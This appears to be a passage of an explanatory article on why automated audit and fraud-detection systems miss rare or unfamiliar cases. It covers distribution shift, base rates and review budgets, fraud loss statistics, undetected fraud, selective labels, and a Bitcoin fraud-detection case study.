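# Why automated auditing and fraud-detection systems fail on rare and unfamiliar cases

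## How do automated audit and fraud-detection systems work, and what is an out-of-distribution case?

Automated audit and fraud-detection systems are computer programs that check payments, benefit claims, tax returns or accounting records and flag those that may be fraudulent or wrong. Banks, government agencies and audit firms use them because they have too many records for people to read. The program usually passes a suspicious case to a person, who investigates and decides.

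Designers build these systems from past or typical data, so a system can work well on cases that resemble that data but poorly on others. It may miss a new kind of fraud or flag an honest person whose circumstances are unusual.

### From a record to a decision

When a customer buys a €900 phone by card from an online shop at two in the morning, the bank receives a record with the card number, the shop, the amount, the time and little else. Software turns this record into features, which are values a model can calculate with, such as how the amount compares with the customer's usual spending, how many minutes have passed since the last payment, and whether the card has paid this shop before. The phone may be a birthday present, but no feature records that, so it cannot affect the result.

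A model then combines the features into a score. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes a common arrangement for payments in which the score runs from 0 to 1 and a set of rules turns it into an action. The score typically represents the probability of fraud given the features. One rule might accept every payment that scores below a threshold of 0.5, while another might decline payments above a certain amount, whatever their score. A single payment can trigger contradictory rules, so the bank also has to rank the rules by priority.

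Suppose the phone scores 0.7 and the system raises an alert. In the retail-banking process described in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), the alert goes to the customer first. If the customer does not respond, a fraud specialist takes over and searches internal and external records, which is slow and expensive. The specialist's verdict usually becomes a new rule or training example for the system, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on using language models for such investigations.

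### Four kinds of system

The oldest approach is the fixed rule, a condition written in advance. Auditors run these rules over a client's journal entries, which record movements of money between accounts in the general ledger. A rule might flag every entry posted on a weekend, or every cash payment above a limit. Rules are easy to explain, but they find only what their writer expected, and they flag many entries. Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditCopilot*, ran standard audit rules over 5,000 synthetic journal entries that included 50 anomalies. The rules flagged all 50 anomalies, but also 942 ordinary entries.

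A supervised classifier learns from past cases labelled fraudulent or legitimate. It suits card payments because customers report purchases they did not make, which supplies many labels. Benefit agencies also use classifiers. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes the scoring tool as a supervised classifier. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that DWP trained it on past fraudulent claims and that requests scoring above a threshold go to staff. The staff member receives no score and does not know that the model made the referral, according to the fairness assessment.

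The model has led to few rejections relative to the 1.4 million advances that DWP pays in a single year. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, and DWP told a parliamentary committee that this directly saved less than £5.0 million. The department had one machine learning model in use and four more in development or testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

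Tax authorities are moving the same way. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, lists audit selection among the uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It found that the agency's inventory of AI uses had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), from the inspectorate for US tax administration, concluded that the agency could use past examination results in its selection models, which means it had unused labels.

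Company audits lack fraud labels, and labelling journal entries on a large scale is practically infeasible, as Mashiko, Kawamata and colleagues (2025) note in *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System*. Researchers in this field therefore mostly use anomaly detectors, which learn what is typical without fraud labels and score each case by how far it departs from that. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) compared nine of them on the ledgers of four real companies. Each posting had ten features, including the account, user, tax code, payment period and size of the amount. The data held no texts and no link between a payment and the invoice it cleared, so every detector had to score one posting at a time. One detector measures the distance from a posting to its nearest neighbours, while another compresses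 the posting, rebuilds it and measures the error. Because the detectors define "unusual" differently, they differ in what they find.

Language models are the newest arrivals. Kadir and colleagues gave theirs each journal entry as a short structured text, with instructions and summary statistics of the ledger, and had it return a verdict and an explanation. On the synthetic entries a small model, Mistral 8B, flagged 60 and caught 48 of the 50 anomalies, while GPT-5-mini caught all 50 but flagged 516. The kinds of system also mix. The researchers added the verdict of an anomaly detector to the prompt, and when they took it out again in a test on a real ledger, one model's false positives went from 32 to 1,973. (On that ledger the "correct" answers came from the audit rules themselves, so a good result there means agreement with the rules. Whether the rules were right is another matter.)

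### Recall, precision and the review budget

Two measures describe how well a system detects fraud. Recall is the share of fraudulent cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent. The two can differ widely. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its system has a recall of 90% and flags 1% of legitimate transactions. The system flags 900 fraudulent transactions and 9,990 legitimate ones, so its precision is about 8%.

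| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The system raises 10,890 alerts, and 900 of them, or 8.3%, are fraud. The other 9,990 are false positives, legitimate cases that the system flags as fraudulent. There are so many because the 1% error rate applies to almost a million honest transactions. The share of alerts that are fraud depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent. With 100 frauds in the million instead of 1,000, the same system would raise 10,089 alerts, and only 90 of them, or 0.9%, would be fraud.

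Staff then have to review the alerts, and the number of cases they can examine in a given period is the review budget. If the bank's staff can examine 1,000, then 9,890 of the 10,890 alerts go unread. If they picked their 1,000 at random from the alerts, they would find about 83 frauds, so recall would fall from 90% before review to roughly 8% after it. Starting with the highest-scoring alerts should find more, but how many more depends on how near the top the scores place the frauds. Both measures also count cases rather than money, which matters because losses vary widely from one fraud to another.

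### Sampling and scoring a whole ledger

Auditors traditionally examine a sample of a company's records. A random sample lets them estimate a total for all the records, which scoring cannot do. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes how DWP samples five or six benefits each year to estimate how much benefit spending it loses to fraud and error. But sampling is a poor way to find a particular rare item. The largest ledger in the study by Gronewald and colleagues holds 279,975 postings. If ten of those belonged to a fraud, a random sample of 100 would have about one chance in 280 of containing any of them.

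Software can score all 279,975 postings, but nobody has checked them all. The auditor starts at the top of the ranking and stops when the review budget runs out. A budget of 100 postings covers 2.9% of the smallest ledger in the study and 0.04% of the largest. Auditors may not investigate every flagged entry either. *Technology FAQ Investigating Exceptions Materiality* (2023), non-binding guidance from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes audit standards, allows them to do further tests on only a sample of the exceptions that a tool finds, if they have a reasonable basis for drawing conclusions about the rest.

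Some organisations combine the two methods. According to *FAA Framework*, card-fraud teams routinely review some random transactions regardless of their score. DWP sends staff a random selection of requests that its model rated low-risk. Without such checks, an organisation learns little about fraud in cases that score below its threshold.

### Four ways in which live data can differ from training data

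The training distribution is the mix of cases in the data used to build the system, including how the features of those cases relate to their outcomes. X stands for the features of a case and Y for whether it is fraud. The standard terms below follow *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to changed conditions.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but a case with given features is as likely to be fraud as before, so P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a bank that starts signing up students as customers will process payments from many new accounts. *ChequeMark* (2026), a study of fraudulent business deposits, imitated something like this with a test set in which 20.7% of clients had accounts less than 18 months old, compared with the usual 5.6%. The paper presents this as a check on concept drift and new fraud patterns. That seems to overstate what it tests,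 since choosing a different mix of accounts mainly changes the inputs. Inputs also change when auditors take a model from one company to another, because the accounts in use and the size of transactions often differ substantially, as Mashiko and colleagues note.

The base rate of fraud may change while fraudulent and honest business each look the same as before. This is called prior probability shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which multiplies the model's odds of fraud by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, studied a well-known set of Bitcoin transactions in which the illicit share falls from 11.6% to 0.3%. With that change, a transaction that scored 50% under the old base rate should score about 2% under the new one.

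If only the base rate had fallen, an uncorrected model would have kept its recall and lost precision, as in the bank example above. Maganti reports the reverse, with recall dropping while precision holds up, and attributes this to the lower base rate. That explanation does not fit the definition. The remaining illicit transactions probably looked different from the earlier ones. Maganti compared the features of each later period with the training data and found the distance nearly constant, but only three of the 960 transactions in one of those periods were illicit, and a comparison of whole periods could hardly detect a change in so few.

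Concept drift is a change over time in how features relate to fraud, so that the same record comes to indicate a different likelihood of fraud. An old account in good standing is normally evidence of honesty. *ChequeMark* mentions fraudsters who build a healthy credit profile for months or years before they exploit it. If enough of them do this, such an account stops being evidence of honesty, even though no field in its record looks unusual.

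Concept drift is hard to distinguish from other changes without labels. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) looked for it in fraud data whose inputs had shifted and whose fraud rate had fallen from 4.32% to 3.13%. The researchers trained a classifier to tell records of the training period from later ones, then added the fraud labels to its inputs. If the relationship between the original inputs and fraud had changed, the labels should have helped the classifier. They did not, and the fraud detector's performance had not dropped significantly, so the researchers concluded that they could detect no concept drift. A bank could run this test only after it knew which of the later cases were fraud.

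Finally, a new kind of fraud can appear. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of an image classifier trained on dogs and cats that is shown a fox. Similarly, a model trained on stolen-card fraud may face a case where a swindler persuades the cardholder to make the payment in person. They treat new classes as one form of change in the link between features and outcomes. Fraud teams can repair a changed link by retraining the model on recent labelled cases, but they have no labelled cases of a fraud that nobody has recognised yet.

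Live data can change in more than one of these ways at once. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) restates a popular taxonomy that includes a category called "other shift" for changes that don't fit the other categories.

### Rare, out-of-distribution and fraudulent

All of these changes concern a body of data, whereas an out-of-distribution case is a single case of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames detecting such cases as a statistical test of whether a single record came from the training distribution or a different one. Such a test can completely miss a fall in the base rate or a changed link, because each record may look familiar on its own.

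"Out-of-distribution", "rare" and "fraudulent" are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A case is rare if few current cases resemble it. Whether it is out-of-distribution depends on the data used to build a particular system, so the same payment can be in-distribution for one bank's model and out-of-distribution for another's. Whether it is fraudulent depends on what somebody did, which the record may not show.

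A case can be rare, out-of-distribution or fraudulent without being either of the other two. A legitimate card payment to a wedding venue is rare, but a large bank's training data will contain thousands of them. If a company reorganises its books and a third of its postings go to accounts that did not exist last year, those postings are out-of-distribution for last year's model, but they are neither rare nor fraudulent. An employee who claims €18 for a taxi ride that never happened commits fraud, but the claim looks like hundreds of others that month, and the training data contained many similar ones.

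A high anomaly score is therefore not a finding of fraud. Similarly, Gronewald and colleagues point out that an anomaly type, a category of irregularity such as an extreme amount or an unusual pair of accounts, is not by itself an audit risk.

Claimants aged 66 and over were rare in the requests for advances that DWP analysed, making up 0.1% of them, because people of that age qualify for Universal Credit only through a partner or a transfer from an older benefit. The model referred them to staff 49 times as often as claimants aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were about a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP urges caution because the group is so small. The pattern was similar but milder for claimants aged 55 to 65, who are less unusual. They were referred 2.8 times as often as the 35 to 44 group, and their referrals were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was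 working less well than expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

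## Where does fraud concentrate?

A few kinds of people or schemes may account for most fraud cases, or for most of the money. Fraud may also concentrate in certain parts of the records, such as entries that accountants type in by hand at the end of the year. An anomaly detector is useful only if fraud concentrates in unusual records. But fraud statistics mostly cover cases and money, and a fraud can cost millions without leaving one unusual record.

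### Many small frauds and a few very large ones

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 occupational frauds from 143 countries and territories. In these frauds, people use their jobs to enrich themselves by misusing their employer's money or property. The median loss was $104,000 and the mean was $1,457,000, 14 times as much. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, while one in five cost at least $1 million.

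These figures set a lower bound on how concentrated the losses are. Even if every case below $1 million cost as much as ACFE's published quartiles allow, those cases, four-fifths of the sample, would make up only 16% of total losses. The remaining fifth therefore accounts for at least 84%. By the same arithmetic, the half of cases with the smallest losses accounts for about 2% at most. The real concentration is probably greater, because ACFE caps the most extreme losses before it calculates a mean.

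Losses are just as uneven within a single common scheme. In billing fraud, an employee gets the employer to pay for something it should not, such as an invoice from a shell company the employee owns. Billing fraud occurred in 21% of cases, with a median loss of $90,000 and a mean of $694,000. The costliest quarter of these frauds must account for more than 80% of the money lost to them, so an expensive fraud can be of a very common type.

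### Senior people, groups and false accounts

Losses rise steeply with the rank of the main perpetrator and with the number of people involved. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of cases in each group by the mean loss.

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Mean loss | Approximate share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | $890,000 | 24% |
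| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | $1,183,000 | 32% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | $4,198,000 | 44% |
| One person | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 | 24% |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 | 18% |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 | 58% |

Owners and executives account for a far larger share of the money lost than of the cases. Their frauds typically ran for 23 months and cost the employer $20,700 a month, compared with 8 months and $6,300 a month for ordinary employees. But frauds by managers and ordinary employees still accounted for more than half of the losses. The mean loss for employees was almost 18 times the median, which means that a few of their frauds were enormous.

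Groups may cause larger losses because they can get around controls that would stop one person. If a company requires one employee to approve a payment and another to release it, a thief needs the other employee to help or not notice. ACFE found the highest median loss, $372,000, in cases where the perpetrator colluded with a customer. The median loss was $240,000 for collusion with a supplier and $200,000 for collusion with other employees.

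By type of scheme, the costliest category is also the rarest. Financial-statement fraud, in which somebody deliberately misstates a company's accounts, occurred in 6% of cases and had a median loss of $1 million. The mean was $13.9 million. Theft and misuse of the employer's assets occurred in 90% of cases, with a median loss of $100,000, and corruption in 45%, with a median of $150,000. (One case can involve several categories, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

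For financial-statement fraud, ACFE asked for the gross amount of the misstatement, because the harm from false accounts spreads among investors, lenders and others and is hard to estimate. If a company overstates its revenue by $5 million, the case is recorded as a $5 million loss, although nobody has taken $5 million. ACFE has amounts for 101 such cases, and at the mean of $13.9 million they add up to about $1.4 billion, or some 40% of the $3.4 billion reported for all cases. The exact share depends on how ACFE capped the extremes, but a good part of the money in the survey is misstatement rather than theft. This probably also explains some of the executives' large share, since false accounts were much more common in cases from upper management than in those from most other departments.

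Rare schemes do not always cost more than common ones. Cash register frauds, such as false refunds, occurred in 3% of cases and had the lowest median loss, $14,000.

### Management override

Senior managers can also use their authority to bypass a company's controls, which is called management override. A finance director might tell a junior accountant to book next year's sale in this year's accounts, or approve an exception to a rule that the director is supposed to enforce. The resulting record may still have all the required approvals.

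ACFE asked respondents for the main weakness that had allowed each fraud. A third named a lack of controls, 19% an override of existing controls, and 18% a lack of management review. Override was the main weakness in roughly a fifth of cases at every rank, so the category must include clerks who got past a control as well as directors who waived one. At that rate, frauds by owners and executives where override was the main weakness would make up about 3% of all cases.

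This figure probably underestimates management override. Respondents could name only one main weakness, and for another fifth of the owners and executives they named a poor "tone at the top", where leaders set a bad example. A company whose owner ignores the rules could be described as having a poor tone at the top, management override or a lack of controls.

### How the frauds came to light

ACFE also asked how each organisation first detected the fraud.

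| First detected through | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. Automated monitoring was the first to detect 3% of the frauds, although such software is common. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of organisations used some form of data analysis against fraud, and roughly half used anomaly detection or automated rules.

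The 3% may understate the recall of these systems, because internal auditors may have used software to find some of their 15%, and a system that blocks a false invoice on the first day may leave nothing for an investigator to describe. The frauds caught by automated monitoring had run for a median of seven months, compared with 12 for those found through tips. Either the software finds fraud early, or it finds the sort of fraud that is easy to find early. ACFE also reports that median losses were 53% lower at organisations that monitored their data proactively, but those organisations may well have had better controls overall. Still, tips exposed about 14 times as many of these frauds as automated monitoring did, and a colleague who gives a tip often knows something that is not in the data.

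### What the survey leaves out

ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who the culprit was. Nearly three in ten respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years but described only one. Small frauds are therefore underrepresented in the survey, and the true median loss is probably well below $104,000.

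The results leave out undetected fraud, and it is hard to guess how this distorts them. If executives hide their frauds better than clerks do, they commit more than 16% of all frauds. But a company may call in a professional investigator for a director's fraud and deal with a clerk's petty theft informally, which would make the executives' share look too large. ACFE's respondents estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue each year to fraud, including undetected fraud. ACFE scales this up to more than $5.5 trillion worldwide. The 5% is the opinion of experienced people, and nobody has counted the undetected cases.

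### Corporate fraud that nobody caught

One way to estimate undetected fraud is to study companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than others. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. When the Enron scandal broke late that year, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched them for similar fraud.

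The researchers counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred them. The share of companies that commit fraud is related to the share that get caught as follows:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught | fraud)

Only exposed frauds can be counted. To estimate the total, the researchers assumed that Andersen's clients had been as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The normal detection rate is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if old frauds had come to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be one-third.

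The actual estimate was also about one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It varied with the definition of fraud, from 29% for securities fraud that auditors had exposed to 52% for cases where the US securities regulator had taken action. After correcting for undetected fraud, the researchers estimated that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. A larger share, 41%, misstate their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical error.

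Both assumptions are open to question. Andersen had more clients in utilities and fewer in banking than its competitors did, and its clients carried more debt. Before the collapse, however, Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than its competitors' clients on any of eight measures of fraud or likely fraud. The largest gap where Andersen's clients did worse was in corrections to published accounts, which 16.4% of them made, compared with 13.7% of the others. If that gap was real, the detection rate for this measure would rise from 34% to about 41%, still leaving most cases undetected.

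Some fraud at Andersen's former clients surely stayed hidden, although the estimate assumes that all of it came out. About a quarter of those clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to another firm. Any fraud that stayed hidden makes the true detection rate lower than estimated, as does any extra scrutiny that other companies received at the time, so the researchers call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound.

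A more serious problem is that "fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the lawsuits ended in settlements and no court established intent. New auditors who feared for their reputations may have insisted on corrections that the old ones would reasonably have let pass, and companies under suspicion may have settled weak claims. Either would inflate the count for Andersen's clients and make undetected fraud look more common than it was. The estimate has also changed. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detection rate at one-quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven.

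The paper's estimate of the cost is less certain than its estimate of the detection rate. Dyck and colleagues took from earlier research that a detected fraud loses a company 25% of its equity value and an undetected one 11%. They combined these figures with their own estimates to get an annual cost of 1.6% of the equity value of US listed companies, or $830 billion in 2021. On these figures, undetected frauds account for nearly half of the cost.

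### Tax evasion that random audits missed

The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to learn about undetected fraud, since random selection does not depend on anybody's suspicion. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) examined 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013 in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*. Auditors found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, compared with only 0.6% in the top 0.01%.

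The IRS's ordinary audits, which mostly target people it suspects, contradict the random audits' suggestion that the richest Americans are the most honest. Each year the ordinary audits covered about 17% of the top 0.01% and found $967 million in unpaid tax. Even if everyone else in that group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, compared with the random audits' estimate of less than 0.05%.

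The researchers then looked for people whose evasion the random audits had missed. From 2008 the US government pursued foreign banks and offered leniency to Americans who disclosed hidden accounts, and tens of thousands came forward. Of those who first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011, 187 had earlier been randomly audited, and the auditors had noticed a problem with foreign accounts in fewer than five of these cases. This sample is small and somewhat skewed, because people whom an audit had already caught would have had nothing left to disclose. But in the random audits as a whole, auditors also found hidden accounts far less often than taxpayers later disclosed them. Almost 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders.

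Audits of individuals also missed income from private businesses. Many wealthy Americans own companies whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income, and an auditor who examined an owner's return usually did not examine the company's books. When the IRS ran a small set of random audits on one type of these companies, it found that they had left out about 20% of their net income, five times the under-reporting of such income found in the audits of individuals.

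After adding estimates for offshore accounts and private businesses, Guyton and colleagues concluded that the top 1% were responsible for between 20% and 44% of all unreported income, rather than the 11.4% implied by the random audits. The range is wide because the data are too sparse to determine how much to add, so the researchers used three sets of assumptions. Their definition of evasion also includes honest mistakes. They note that in 2020 DeBacker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the random audits, but they argue against taking it as a sign that high earners comply more. The comparison with ordinary audits makes that interpretation hard to defend for the very highest earners, although it doesn't establish how much evasion there is.

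The claim has also narrowed. Reck, Risch and Zucman, three of the five researchers, earlier applied it to random audits as they existed at the time. The 2025 version limits it to the procedures of 2006 to 2013 and allows that improved random audits might do better. Random selection removes the bias in whom an auditor examines, but the auditor can still find only what the available documents and time permit. The same applies to the random reviews that banks and benefit agencies use to check their models. When a reviewer misses a well-hidden fraud, it enters the data as an honest case.

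### Card fraud

In payment-card fraud, by contrast, a thief with a stolen card number often makes several purchases within hours or days, each limited by what the card and the shop allow. Once the cardholder reports them, the bank has several labelled examples of a pattern that other thieves are probably using too. Some card frauds are large or unusual, but the small ones give banks a steady supply of examples.

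When frauds are small and similar in size, the number missed is a fair guide to the money lost. A bank that misses ten card frauds of about €80 each loses about €800. Ten missed employee frauds from ACFE's survey could cost less than $220,000 if they came from the cheapest quarter of cases, or more than $10 million if they came from the costliest fifth. A recall of 90% is therefore a much better guide to losses from card fraud than from employee fraud, and a threshold that suits one may be wrong for the other.

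### Are fraudulent records unusual?

Auditors often pay special attention to journal entries made by hand, posted late in the accounting period or posted on the orders of senior staff. This is sensible, because an executive who wants to improve the year's results has to change the books before they close, and routine automatic postings offer little opportunity to do so. However, ACFE provides little evidence on whether known frauds actually involved such entries. Perpetrators created fraudulent journal entries in 9% of its cases, altered existing entries in 6% and deleted or omitted them in 5%. They used paper documents more often, forging them in 39% of cases and altering them in 33%. These percentages count cases rather than entries, so they don't show who posted the entries, when, or whether by hand.

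A fraud can cause a large total loss even when every record in it is of normal size, so loss figures cannot show whether the individual records are unusual. Executive frauds and false accounts are costly, but an anomaly detector in a ledger usually scores one posting at a time. An executive who took the median loss of $475,000 in equal weekly payments over the median 23 months would take about $4,750 a week, which is unremarkable in a large company's ledger. The typical billing fraud cost $6,400 a month.

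Financial-statement fraud is also rare among frauds, but its accounting entries are not necessarily unusual. A company that records sales too early may post them to the same accounts, in the same amounts and with the same descriptions as its real sales. Hidden offshore income does not appear on the tax return at all, so a search for outliers on the return cannot find it.

Some frauds leave outliers. For example, a false revenue entry of $5 million on the last day of the year may be the strangest line in the ledger. The evidence suggests that losses are concentrated in large cases, frauds by senior people and certain rare schemes, but it does not establish whether fraudulent records look strange, ordinary or a mixture of both.

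To test whether a trait such as manual posting points to fraud, researchers would need to know how common it is among both honest and fraudulent entries. Suppose a ledger has 100,000 entries, ten of them fraudulent, and 80% of the fraudulent entries and 20% of the honest ones are manual. Manual entries would then be four times as likely to be fraudulent as the average entry, but an auditor who read only those would still read about 2,500 for each fraudulent one.

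## Why do models trained on past fraud miss new kinds?

A supervised classifier learns from frauds that people have found and labelled. Many corporate frauds and hidden offshore accounts are never labelled, and a scheme invented next month cannot be in the training data. The classifier still scores these cases, but the score depends mostly on how the model happens to extrapolate from the cases it learned from.

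### What training leaves open

Training uses n past cases, each with features x and a label y that is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. A program adjusts the model f to make its average error on these cases as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training measures a model's average error only on past cases. If the largest past payment was $40,000, two models could score every past payment identically, and so have the same average error, while one gives an $11 million payment a 1% chance of fraud and the other gives it 99%.

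A decision tree, for example, sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions and scores each group by the share of past cases in it that were fraudulent. Suppose a company trains a tree on its supplier payments, and the last question about size is whether the payment exceeds $10,000. The training data contains 200 payments above that amount, the largest of which was $40,000, and four of the 200 were fraudulent. A new payment of $11,000 scores 2%, and so does a payment of $11 million, because the tree has no further question about size. Training did not add one at, say, $1 million because a question that puts all past payments on the same side does not reduce the error.

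The score can be too low or too high. The $11 million payment may be a fraud larger than any the company has seen, in which case 2% is far too low. If 150 of the 200 past payments had been fraudulent, the same payment would have scored 75%, and the company might have accused a manager who was legitimately buying a warehouse for it.

Fraud classifiers often combine hundreds of decision trees, but all the trees draw their thresholds from the same range of past payments, so adding more does not help with payments outside that range. Logistic regression fails differently because it calculates the log-odds of fraud as a weighted sum of the features, which keeps rising or falling at the same rate beyond the data. Suppose a model trained on payments of up to $40,000 sets the log-odds at −5 plus 0.2 for every $1,000. A payment of $11,000 then scores about 6%, while one of $11 million scores almost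 exactly 100%. If the weight were negative, the $11 million payment would score almost zero, but the training data contain no payments large enough to support either score.

New kinds of fraud don't always involve extreme values. When a swindler persuades a cardholder to make a payment, the cardholder uses their own card, phone and PIN. Past payments with those features were nearly always honest, so the model gives this one a low fraud score.

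### Why a confident score does not mean a familiar case

It is tempting to treat a score of 99% or 1% as a sign that the model has seen many similar cases. Bayes' theorem shows why this does not follow:

odds of fraud given x = odds of fraud overall × P(x | fraud) / P(x | legitimate)

For a given base rate of fraud, the probability that a payment is fraudulent depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, which can both be tiny: how likely that kind of payment is among frauds and how likely it is among legitimate payments. Suppose one kind makes up 1 in 100 frauds and 1 in 100,000 legitimate payments, while another makes up 1 in 10 million frauds and 1 in 10 billion legitimate payments. The ratio is 1,000 for both, so with a base rate of 1%, both have a 91% probability of fraud. But a bank may have thousands of examples of the first kind and none of the second. Without examples, it cannot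 estimate the second ratio from data, so a classifier's 91% for such a payment would be an extrapolation.

Agreement among models is not much better as evidence. If a forest of 500 trees gives the $11 million payment a low score, all 500 may have grouped it with past payments of $10,000 to $40,000.

Developers sometimes reduce overconfidence in a model's scores with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. This leaves the order of the cases unchanged, and a score of 50% stays at 50%, so it cannot separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. When Maganti applied it to four models of Bitcoin fraud, their average calibration error changed by about 0.002. A case's familiarity depends on how common its features are among all cases, which anomaly detectors try to measure directly.

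### Missing and late labels

An organisation could notice these failures if it learned the truth about every case, but it usually investigates only those that somebody flagged. When outcomes are known only for chosen cases, statisticians call them selective labels. The problem is worse in fraud data, because organisations normally record uninvestigated cases as legitimate rather than unknown.

Suppose a benefit agency receives 400 claims with similar features, and 100 of them are part of a new fraud scheme. Its model flags 20 of the claims, and investigators confirm five as fraudulent. The agency has recorded only those five fraudulent claims, all of which the model flagged, so it measures the model's recall on these claims as 100% when the true figure is 5%.

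A model retrained on these records will probably flag fewer claims like these 400 than the old one did, because 25% of them are fraudulent but only 1.25% are labeled as fraud. A better model would also look bad when tested on the same records. If it flagged exactly the 100 fraudulent claims, 95 of them would count as false positives, and its measured precision would be 5%. Reviewing randomly chosen claims can reveal part of this problem.

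Card fraud suffers less from selective labels, because cardholders report many of the frauds that the bank missed. But they may do so weeks later, when they read a statement. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues built a fraud detector around this delay in 2018, using more than 75 million card transactions from an industrial partner. Investigators could check only a few alerts promptly, and labels for the other transactions came later. The researchers trained one classifier on the investigators' recent verdicts and another on the older, delayed labels, then combined the two scores. In a single training set, the older data would outweigh the recent verdicts, which are few and come only from payments that already looked suspicious.

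Newer systems still face the delay in labelling fraud. *Outsmarting the Chameleon* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it on Douyin, a Chinese video platform where hosts sell goods and talk to viewers in live streams. Staff review suspicious streams by hand, so confirmed labels lag behind the swindlers' latest methods. In accounting fraud, the delay lasts years.

### A sudden failure on Bitcoin transactions

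Maganti's study of Bitcoin is a useful test case because the models' performance collapsed at a known point and the study's explanation of the collapse is open to challenge. The data come from Elliptic, a company that analyses blockchains. They cover 203,769 transactions in 49 periods of about two weeks each, and 46,564 of the transactions are labelled illicit or licit. Two transactions are linked if bitcoins flow from one to the other.

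Several earlier studies had used graph neural networks, which combine each transaction's features with those of linked transactions. This is sensible because money launderers pass funds through chains of transactions. Their reported F1 scores were 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a random forest (a large set of decision trees) trained on the features alone. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

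But in those studies the network could use the features and links of the later test transactions during training, though not their labels. A bank would not have data on future transactions. Maganti therefore trained each model only on the first 34 periods, tested it on the last 15, and repeated this with ten random starting points. This reversed the ranking, with the random forest scoring 0.821 and the best graph network, GraphSAGE, scoring 0.689.

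When Maganti let GraphSAGE use the later transactions during training, its score fell to 0.294. This is odd because access to test data normally raises a score, and the earlier studies had reached 0.70 or more with the same kind of access. The set-ups must differ in some other way. The result is a good reason to distrust the old ranking, but it doesn't explain the old scores.

All the models, including a version of GraphSAGE, performed much worse after period 42. Maganti links the drop to the closure of darknet markets, tighter controls at exchanges and a fall in the price of bitcoin.

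| Period | Illicit share | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83.4% | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 57.7% | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 36.0% | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 5.6% | 0.016 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.012 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 4.0% | 0.027 |

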